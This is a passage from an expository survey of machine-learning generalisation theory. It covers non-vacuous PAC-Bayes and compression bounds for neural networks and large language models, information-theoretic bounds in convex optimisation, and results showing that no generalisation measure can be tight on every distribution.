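Adding noise to the weights reduces the bound's complexity term because the description has to specify each weight only as precisely as the noise allows. If large changes to many of the weights hardly affect the predictions, the noise can be wide and the description short. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, guessed that SGD ends in regions of weight space where this holds, and used that guess to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples.

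Dziugaite and Roy (2017) split the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained networks on 55,000 images until the training error was almost zero. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution centred on its trained value, and took another 200,000 gradient steps on the means and variances to minimise the bound. They centred the prior at the random initial weights, so the bound's complexity term depends on how far training moved the weights.

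For a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights, the relative entropy was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. With the confidence terms included, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.094. The noisy network had a training error of 2.8%, and the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) stays within 0.094 is 0.161, so its true error is at most 16.1%. The simpler square-root form would have given a bound of about 24.5%.

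Across six architectures, the largest with 2.4 million weights, the bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The error on held-out images was about 3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the 600-unit network on random labels, the relative entropy rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

Later bounds for image classifiers came much closer to the real error. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6% on all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

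### From images to language models

Language models raise two new difficulties. The usual loss, −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, can be arbitrarily large. The tokens of a text also depend on one another, so they are not independent examples.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss. They addressed the second by treating each document as one example. That leaves few examples for a model with 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2 small, so they trained it from scratch with its weights restricted to a low-dimensional family. A very short file could then describe the trained model.

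The bound on the model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for uniform guessing. This shows that the model learned something general, but its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the normally trained network was 70.76, far above the figure for guessing.

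Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Their bound applies to the expected loss when every context in the data is held fixed and the next token is drawn afresh. For a fixed model, the differences between expected and actual losses form a martingale difference sequence, so Azuma's inequality can replace Hoeffding's. The number of examples rises to 9 billion for the OpenWebText dataset and 1.2 trillion for Amber, so the bound can remain informative with much larger model files. This let Lotfi and colleagues use publicly available models, either rounding the weights themselves or taking versions that others had already rounded.

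| Model | What the bound covers | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, restricted training | New documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | New next tokens in given contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | New next tokens in given contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | New next tokens in given contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 |

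The larger LLaMA2 model fits the text better but has the worse bound. Its file is about ten times as long, which roughly triples the penalty.

A bound of 7.6 bits could reflect word frequencies alone. To test this, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which store how often each token follows the last k tokens. The lowest bound was 10.5 bits, at k = 1. At k = 4, the tables were so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. GPT-2 must therefore have captured longer patterns in a compact form.

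The token-level guarantee doesn't cover contexts that don't occur in the data. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually uncertain enough that a model can't do well by memory alone. They also estimated the quantity that their bound limits for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, although they used very few models.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by using how much the loss varies from token to token. If C is the description length per training token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and V is the vocabulary size, the main penalty falls from order √C·ln V to order C·ln V, much as Bernstein's inequality improved the sample-size bound for ERM.

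They studied models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In their typical case, with 3 bits per weight and V = 50,000, C is about 1/9. The main penalty is 1.2 nats, capping the loss adds about 0.5, and the rounding error and the variation of the loss together add a little over 0.1. These terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2, giving a bound of about 4, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing.

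Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints, and found that it improves with model size. At a fixed number of bits per weight, though, C stays the same, so the two largest penalties don't shrink. The improvement comes from the lower training loss and the two small terms.

A second estimate of description length does shrink relative to the data. For each token, it takes the loss when the token first appeared in training and subtracts the final model's loss on that token, then adds up the differences. The total measures how much the model learned from the data, regardless of how many weights it has. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so C falls with scale. For the Pythia models, this estimate gives worse bounds than counting bits, but extrapolation suggests it would give better ones above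 roughly 20 to 30 billion weights.

### Which network does the bound describe?

Each of these guarantees applies to a modified version of the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy bound the error of a network with noisy weights, and the language-model bounds cover compressed or rounded models whose predictions are mixed with some uniform guessing. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same way as uniform convergence when one tries to remove the noise.

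Wilson answers that a bound for a single model needs no noise, since every network stored on a computer is a finite file. He adds that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newer language-model bounds no longer need drastic compression. This is a good answer for the LLaMA2 models, because people use the 2-bit versions, but a weak one for the 2023 GPT-2 bound, where compression more than doubled the loss.

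For classifiers, the original network's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the probability that the two disagree on a new input. One can estimate that probability from fresh unlabelled inputs, but this uses new data, so it no longer explains generalisation from the training sample alone. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) takes a more theoretical route from compressibility to a bound on the original network.

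### A soft preference in a large class

Wilson concludes from these bounds that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. A learner can avoid overfitting by excluding complicated candidates. It can also keep them all and prefer the simpler ones among those that fit the data, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

Wilson's running example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of 2^j·w_j² on the coefficient w_j of x^j. When fitted to data from a smooth curve, it relies mostly on low powers and describes the curve well. When fitted to pure noise, it still passes through every point. The networks of Zhang and colleagues behave the same way, and in both cases the ability to fit noise gives the class a high Rademacher complexity. In a second experiment, Wilson compared unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a polynomial of degree 15 whose penalty grows with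 the power. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others on three target functions, for every training set size from 10 to 100.

Wilson explains double descent in a similar way. As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again. Beyond that size, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Wilson argues that flat regions, where moving the weights hardly changes the loss, take up a growing share of these settings, so training becomes more likely to end in one. The weights of a flat solution can be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits, so a larger network can have a shorter description.

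There is little evidence for this last step in language models. In 2023 experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, going from 124 million to 849 million weights on the same data improved the bound only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits. They had tuned the smallest model most carefully, so the real effect may be larger. Among the rounded GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models, the larger ones have worse bounds. Wilson also holds that the choice of optimiser matters little, but the results on Guess & Check are mixed on this point.

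### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this argument changes the meaning of simplicity. In the classical theory, a small class of models guarantees a small generalisation gap on every distribution, even if each model in it is complicated. According to the newer explanations, training picks a simple model, but how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it.

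Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these values, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps 0 to 9. Most people find the first simpler, but the second would be simpler in a language that had a short name for it. They add that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, so a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem.

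Sterkenburg and colleagues apply this to the compression bounds. Such a bound is small only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and the bound doesn't explain why they would be. They note that the 2022 work on image classifiers relies here on the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is the kind of assumption they want justified.

Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far, though, in saying that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of individual models to generalisation. The countable hypothesis bound connects a model's file size to its generalisation gap on every distribution, as long as the file format was fixed before seeing the data. That a fitted network has a short file is also measured rather than assumed. They themselves remark that Wilson's bound is essentially a classical one, from a method that trades training error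 against the complexity of nested classes. Their objection does hold against the further claim that the bound explains why short files suffice.

Wilson argues that neural networks and real-world data both lean towards low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Ebtekar and colleagues try to justify this preference. They measure program length relative to all the information the learner already has, and prove that another predictor can outperform the ideal learner under this measure only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about the data. The ideal learner is not computable, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will predict well in absolute terms.

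### A certificate or an explanation?

Held-out data gives a better guarantee of performance with less work, so the justification for these bounds must be that they depend on what makes generalisation possible.

Training on random labels makes these bounds vacuous, and shuffling the tokens within each text makes the GPT-2 bounds worse. Lotfi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequences, some generated by short arithmetic expressions and others random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models stopped reproducing the random sequences much sooner than the structured ones. Memorised detail seems to take up most of a model's bits, while patterns that carry over to new data seem to need few.

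None of these bounds explains why ordinary training arrives at a compressible network. Finzi and colleagues concede this about their own result. They infer from the training curve that the model absorbed little information per token, but a different curve would have implied a different amount, and they have no theory of why the curve has the shape it does.

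## Why no bound can be tight for every distribution, 2020 to 2026

Another quantity might explain generalisation better than uniform convergence does. Candidates include how much an algorithm's output reveals about its training data, and a penalty that the algorithm minimises even though it isn't part of the objective. Stochastic convex optimisation is a good test for such proposals because it has algorithms that provably reach an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension. A measure that explains their success should not grow with the dimension either.

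### How much of its sample a learner must retain

An algorithm that ignores its data cannot overfit, and one that uses the data only slightly cannot overfit much. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky made this precise in 2017 with a bound whose formula contains no class, dimension or prior. Let I be the mutual information between the sample of n points and the output, which is the average number of nats that one reveals about the other. If the losses lie in an interval of length Δ, the expected generalisation gap is at most Δ·√(I/(2n)).

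Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, showed that the mutual information I can reintroduce a dependence on the dimension. The paper uses a simple convex problem in which each example is a point z whose d coordinates are each 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss of x is ‖x − z‖². The expected loss is lowest at the mean of z, and the excess risk of x is its squared distance from that mean. Averaging the training examples gives an expected excess risk of at most 1/n in any dimension.

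Suppose n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and a fair coin decides every sign. Each coordinate of the average gives the number of positive signs in 100 tosses, which is about 3 nats of information, so the whole output contains about 3 million nats. The losses lie between 0 and 4, but the information bound on the generalisation gap is about 490, while the true gap averages 0.02.

Livni proves that the amount of information a learner retains must still depend on d, even if the learner rounds its output or adds noise to it. If an algorithm reaches an expected excess risk of ε < 1/54 with n examples on every problem of this kind, then on at least one of them its output carries at least order d/(ε⁵n⁶) nats of information about the examples, up to logarithmic factors.

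The proof draws each coin's mean at random between −1/3 and 1/3. A learner that ignores the tosses and always guesses 0 has a mean squared error of 1/27, the variance of the mean. By the fingerprinting lemma, a tool from privacy research, the squared error plus a weighted correlation between the learner's errors and the tosses is at least 1/27. A learner with a squared error of 1/54 must therefore have a weighted correlation of at least 1/54. This correlation implies some mutual information, and adding it up over the coordinates gives a total proportional to d.

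The constants are very weak. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the information bound is vacuous only above about 10^47 dimensions. But Livni also reports a finer analysis for learners that nearly minimise the training loss, where the information bound is at best of order √(d/n). The covering argument already gave the same order for every ERM.

Uniform convergence works for this problem. The term ‖x‖² appears in both F(x) and F_S(x), so it cancels in their difference and leaves a linear function of x. On average, the most that population risk exceeds empirical risk anywhere in the ball is therefore at most of order 1/√n. The reverse holds in Feldman's problem, where uniform convergence fails but the information bound is exactly zero, because SGD always returns the origin and so its output carries no information about the sample.

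### Telling training examples from new ones

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a less strict measure in 2020. They draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training sample. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is how much the output reveals about the tosses to someone who can see all 2n examples. It is at most n bits, and the expected gap is at most of order √(CMI/n). For binary classification, CMI gives optimal bounds when some classifier in the class makes no errors.

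The bound does not help with the averages above. The average's inner product is about 0.01 with a training example and about 0 with a new one, and both vary randomly by only about 0.0001. Anyone who has the average can therefore recover all 100 coin tosses, and the bound stays at a constant however large n is.

Livni asked whether some other algorithm could reach the usual 1/√n error with a CMI well below √n. Training on only √n of the examples lowers the CMI to order √n, but raises the error to order n^(−1/4). Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) settled the question in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* by showing that for every learner with excess risk ε, there is a convex problem on which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε², or 1/ε if the losses are strongly convex. At ε = 1/√n, the CMI in the general case is at least of order n, so the generalisation bound based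 on it is useless at the accuracy that good algorithms reach. They also constructed an adversary that identifies a significant fraction of the training examples in certain convex problems. The inner-product test is a simple example of how this can be done.

### Gradient descent that gives its sample away

These lower bounds cover all learners. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) studied only gradient descent, with the small steps and long runs for which stability guarantees that it learns. They analysed about 2n² steps, each of size roughly n^(−3/2), on a version of the hidden-coordinate problem that includes the steering term of Amir, Koren and Livni.

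For n = 100, about 15,000 coordinates are hidden in all the training examples. Gradient descent lowers each of them by about 0.00045 and leaves the others almost at zero. The output is within 0.06 of the origin and predicts almost as well as the origin, but it shows which coordinates are hidden. A training example has a zero at every one of these coordinates, and a fresh example almost certainly doesn't, so one can again identify the training sample from the output. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is of order n and the ordinary mutual information is at least of order n³, although the true generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n.

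One remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the output, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. The analysis must then add the resulting change in risk to the information bound. Here the dimension is about 2 × 10^34, and noise of size 0.00045 in every coordinate would have a total length of about 6 × 10^13. Projecting the noisy output back to the ball leaves a point on its surface, where the risk is high. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the information bound plus the change in risk stays above a constant at every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. They also show that two kinds of PAC-Bayes bound fail on the same construction.

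This result is weaker than it may look, because the dimension is exponential in n and the failure is specific to noise that treats all coordinates alike. Replacing the output with the origin would work well here, though one has to know the problem to choose the origin. The origin carries no information about the sample. Since the losses are 4-Lipschitz and the output is close to the origin, the replacement changes the risk by at most 0.22 at n = 100 and by order 1/√n in general.

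### No single hidden penalty

Another common explanation is implicit bias. Among the solutions that fit the data equally well, the algorithm may find the one that minimises some hidden penalty, such as the norm for linear models. Dauber and colleagues showed in 2020 that no fixed penalty accounts for the algorithm's solution in all convex problems.

A small example in the plane shows why this is plausible. Consider two training losses:

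- max{|x₁ − 1|, x₂ − 1}
- max{|x₁ − 1|, 3(1 − x₁) + x₂ − 1}

Both losses have the same minimisers, the points with x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. On the upper loss, gradient descent from the origin moves straight right to (1, 0), the minimiser closest to the origin. On the lower loss, it starts in the direction (3, −1), turns right at (3/7, −1/7), and ends near (1, −1/7). A penalty that picked one point from the set of minimisers would have to pick the same point for both losses. Gradient descent reaches different points because its path depends on the whole shape of the loss, which can't be recovered from the set of minimisers.

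Dauber and colleagues also considered penalties that may change with the distribution. They showed that a broad class of these, including all strongly convex ones, cannot explain why SGD generalises. Their result doesn't exclude implicit bias as an explanation for particular models, such as linear ones.

### Comparing measures on trained networks

While theorists worked on convex problems, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested proposed complexity measures on real networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the usual hyperparameters, and compared more than 40 measures with the measured generalisation gap. Some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising. Jiang and colleagues also remarked that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep learning tasks,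 so proving such a bound is no evidence that its complexity measure causes generalisation.

Earlier work had summarised each generalisation measure by averages. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages hide failures, and that a theory should hold in every environment, meaning every set of experimental conditions. They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures and found that every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, unlike the norm-based bounds that grew with training-set size in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments.

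Better measures might still turn up. But there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any will work everywhere.

### One pair, two possible errors

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if, for every algorithm and every distribution, it is close with high probability to the population risk F(h) of the learned classifier h. In their main setting, where some classifier in the class makes no errors, such a bound exists exactly when F(h) can be estimated to within ε from h and the sample S. Adding ε to that estimate gives a bound that is at most 2ε too high.

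Suppose the distribution is uniform over 1,000 images, the class contains every possible labelling of them, and the sample has 500 examples. At least half the images are then missing from the sample. Now imagine two ways in which the same pair of h and S could arise:

- The true labelling is h, and the algorithm is one that returns h whenever h fits the data. The population risk is 0.
- The true labelling is a random one that fits the data, and the algorithm picked h at random from everything that fits. On the missing images h is right about half the time, so its population risk is about 25% or more.

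The formula returns the same number in both cases, so it is off by about 12.5 points or more in at least one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for any class of large VC dimension d and any n up to d/2, no formula can guarantee an accuracy better than about 1/8. Any formula that does well on algorithms of the kind in the upper case is wrong for roughly half of all pairs of an ERM and a labelling, so the failure is not limited to one unusual distribution.

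Bounds based on file size are also not tight for every distribution. If the true labelling is random and the learner outputs it by luck, the error is 0 but the bound is vacuous.

The theorem is more general than the earlier negative results. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument concerns uniform convergence, and Bartlett and Long's concerns one interpolator. This theorem applies to any bound that is a function of the sample, the classifier and the class, however the bound is proved.

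### When the bound may depend on the algorithm

An algorithm that returns h whenever possible is artificial, and a bound for it has little practical use. A bound for SGD could use the fact that SGD produced the classifier. Gastpar and colleagues therefore allow the bound to depend on a complete description of the algorithm, and find a trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound.

Their example uses parity functions on strings of 30 bits. Each function is defined by a set of positions and returns 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. There are 2^30 such functions, and any two disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that outputs a parity function has an error of either 0 or 1/2.

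Suppose the learner gets 20 random labelled strings and favours 2^20 of these parity functions, which form a linear subspace. It returns a favoured function that fits the data whenever one exists. For about 29% of the possible lists of strings, every list of 20 labels fits exactly one favoured function, so the learner returns the one that fits. Its error is then 0 if the true function is favoured and 1/2 if it is any other parity function. For these lists, if the true function is drawn at random from either group, the labels look like 20 fair coin tosses, so the sample gives no information about which group the function came from.

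If both groups are equally likely, any estimate is off by at least 1/4 at least half of the time on these lists. Overall, it fails with a probability of at least 14%, the figure that Gastpar and colleagues prove for all learners with such a bias. With 11 labels instead of two, the errors are 0 or 10/11, and any estimate is off by about 0.45 with a probability above 40%, so flipping a coin between the two values would do nearly as well.

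A learner with no preferred functions returns a random parity function among those that fit the sample. About a thousand functions fit 20 examples, so this learner's expected error is almost exactly 1/2 whichever parity function is correct. An error bound of 1/2 is therefore tight for it on every distribution, but it never learns anything. The biased learner does better on a million functions, and for that reason nobody can certify its success from the sample.

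Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge how much interpretation their result needs. Their definition of an overparameterised setting requires that no algorithm can learn the whole collection of distributions from n examples, and does not depend on the number of parameters. A critic could say that the distributions met in practice don't satisfy this condition. Some network architectures can learn certain parity functions with SGD, but that is weak evidence about image classifiers. One could also argue that uniform tightness doesn't matter, since a held-out set shows whether a bound is tight in a given case. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state the distributions on which it is tight, or make an assumption about the algorithm that rules out this kind of bias.

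### Stability makes tight bounds possible again

In a later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues require the estimate to be accurate only on average over a given collection of distributions. This weaker requirement makes negative results harder to prove.

They find the same problem for any learner biased towards a set of about 2^n functions, any two of which agree on about half the inputs. The learner returns a function from this set whenever one fits the data. Any estimate of the learner's error is then off by at least about 1/4 with a probability of at least 0.16.

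Tight bounds fail when the number of functions is close to 2^n, where n is the number of examples, because the learner's success then depends on chance. Each example eliminates about half of the wrong functions, so with n = 20 and about a million functions, one wrong function survives on average. The probability that exactly one survives is about 37%. In that case the learner has two equally good candidates and picks the wrong one half of the time, so any estimate of its error fails in at least 18% of cases overall. With only a thousand functions, the sample would almost always identify the true function. With a billion, about a thousand wrong functions would survive, so the learner would nearly always be wrong and an estimate of 1/2 would nearly always be right.

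Such a learner is also very unstable. Removing a few examples means that more functions fit the rest, and the learner may choose one that agrees with its previous output only half the time. Gastpar and colleagues prove that a tight bound exists if the learner is stable enough that deleting several examples barely changes the loss of its output.

Stability should help because it allows the error to be estimated from the original sample alone. Running the algorithm without 738 of the training examples, then measuring the error on those 738, estimates the error of the smaller run to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. By stability, the full run has nearly the same error. This is a form of cross-validation, so it certifies how well the output generalises but doesn't explain why. An explanation would also have to show why the algorithm is stable on this kind of data.

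They also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which one can read as the uncertainty about the population risk that remains once the sample is known. For the biased parity learner, that risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1/4, while the standard deviation for the learner without favourites is close to zero.

Gastpar and colleagues' general lower bound for classes of VC dimension d covers sample sizes only up to √d/10. They list the range between √d and d as open.

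### Size does not say which functions to prefer

Ebtekar and colleagues also examine what complexity measures can express. They observe that adding the same function g to every member of a class of real-valued functions doesn't change the class's Rademacher complexity, because g shifts every member's correlation with the random signs by the same amount, which averages to zero.

Only the radius of a ball of weight vectors therefore matters, not its location, as with generalised linear models. The usual bound for linear functions has the largest norm in the class as a factor, which suggests that short weight vectors are easier to learn than long ones. Ebtekar and colleagues call this an artefact of the proof.

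Other measures behave the same way. Flipping every classifier's labels on a fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged. Transforming the prior and the learned distribution together does not change PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap. Stability is defined without reference to the kind of function the algorithm returns.

In their arithmetic example modulo 19, the function x belongs to the class of all functions a₁x + a₀. The competing cubic fits the same three data points and belongs to the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which is the first class shifted by x³ − 4x². Each class has 361 members, so every guarantee based on size is identical for the two.

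Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that choosing a small class can prevent overfitting and putting a soft preference on a universal class can prevent underfitting, but that preventing both requires an assumption about the world. Past success cannot supply that assumption, because if each of N problems has its own unknown function, guessing the next function from the earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Some bias therefore has to come from outside the data, and the only answer they know of is a preference for programs that are short relative to the information the learner already has.

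A critic could reply to the shift argument that a complexity measure only needs to bound the gap between training and test error, because training error can then distinguish the classes. Suppose the true function is x and the sample contains ten different inputs. A member of the shifted class can equal x at no more than three points, because the difference is a cubic polynomial, so its training error is at least 70%. The unshifted class contains x and so can fit the sample perfectly. Training error therefore separates the two classes without any notion of simplicity. This reply works as long as someone has listed a few classes in advance, but Ebtekar and colleagues would answer that choosing the list introduces the bias.

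This invariance applies to the predictions but may not extend to the losses. When a loss depends on many outputs at once, as in Magen and Shamir's example, moving the ball away from the origin can make uniform convergence fail.

The step from "some bias is necessary" to a bias towards short programs is easier to dispute. The counting argument treats all functions as equally likely, and a critic can say that a bias which has worked for centuries needs no deeper foundation than any other empirical claim. Ebtekar and colleagues regard that as circular, but their own theorem doesn't remove the circularity, since it doesn't guarantee that their ideal learner predicts well. They say the evidence that trained networks come close to this ideal is preliminary. Some of that evidence concerns random search, where wide networks with random weights tend to compute functions that much narrower networks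 can also compute. They leave open whether this preference extends to short programs in general, and what it means for training by gradient descent.
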